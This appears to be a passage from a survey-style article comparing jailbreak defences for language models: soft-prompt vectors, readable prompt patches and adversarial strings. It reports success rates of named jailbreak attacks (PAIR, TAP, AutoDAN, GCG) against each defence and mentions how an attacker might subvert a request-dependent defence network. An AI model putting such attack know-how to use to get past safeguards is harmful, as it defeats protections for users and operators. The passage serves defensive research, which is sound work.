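DRO defends against jailbreaks with a soft prompt, which is made of continuous vectors. When Xiong and colleagues tested it on Mistral, static attacks succeeded 28.3% of the time on average, compared with 2.0% for DPP, but DRO's win rate was ten points higher. DRO stopped PAIR and TAP almost completely, but AutoDAN still succeeded 76% of the time. The comparison favours DPP because its patch includes an instruction to use one of the phrases that the scoring counts as a refusal.

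*Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed vectors with ones that depend on the request. A small network reads the model's activations at a middle layer, computes defensive vectors from them and inserts these at a later layer. The researchers report a clear advantage over fixed prompts, especially on models with weak safety training and on harmless requests that look ambiguous. RPO has done worst in these cases, where a defence that responds to the request has an obvious advantage. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, and an attacker who knows the network could try to write prompts that make it produce the wrong vectors.

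### Strings, sentences and vectors compared

| | Meaningless strings (RPO) | Readable prompts (DPP) | Vectors (DefensiveTokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of search | Difficult, one token at a time | Depends on a good starting prompt | Easiest, by ordinary gradient descent |
| Transfer | Partial, including to GPT-4 | Possible on any model, but Xiong and colleagues optimised a new patch for each | None |
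| Readability | None | Fluent, but may not explain the effect | None |
| Access needed to search | Gradients | Probabilities of given answers | Gradients |
| Access needed to use | Text input | Text input | Vector input |
| Strongest attack tested | Reinforcement learning, 98% | PAIR and TAP with the patch in place, 84% on Mistral | GCG with the vectors known, 25% to 74% |

The results in the last row can't be used to rank the three defences, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker far more attempts against RPO than PAIR had against DPP, and DefensiveTokens was tested on a different problem. A fair test would use the same model, training objective and attacker, and vary only whether the defence is a meaningless string, readable sentences or continuous vectors. Chen and colleagues came closest when they compared an evolved prompt with vectors, but they trained the prompt on at most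 1,200 examples and the vectors on 51,000.

An operator who rents a closed model can only use text, and a readable patch has practical advantages over a meaningless string. It is less likely to provoke remarks about typing errors, and a person can catch an instruction about defective components before customers see it. A company with its own weights can use vectors, but it can also retrain the model, and retraining gave better resistance to GCG than vectors did on all four models in Chen and colleagues' tests. Vectors make most sense for a company that wants to let each developer decide whether the extra security is worth the drawbacks.
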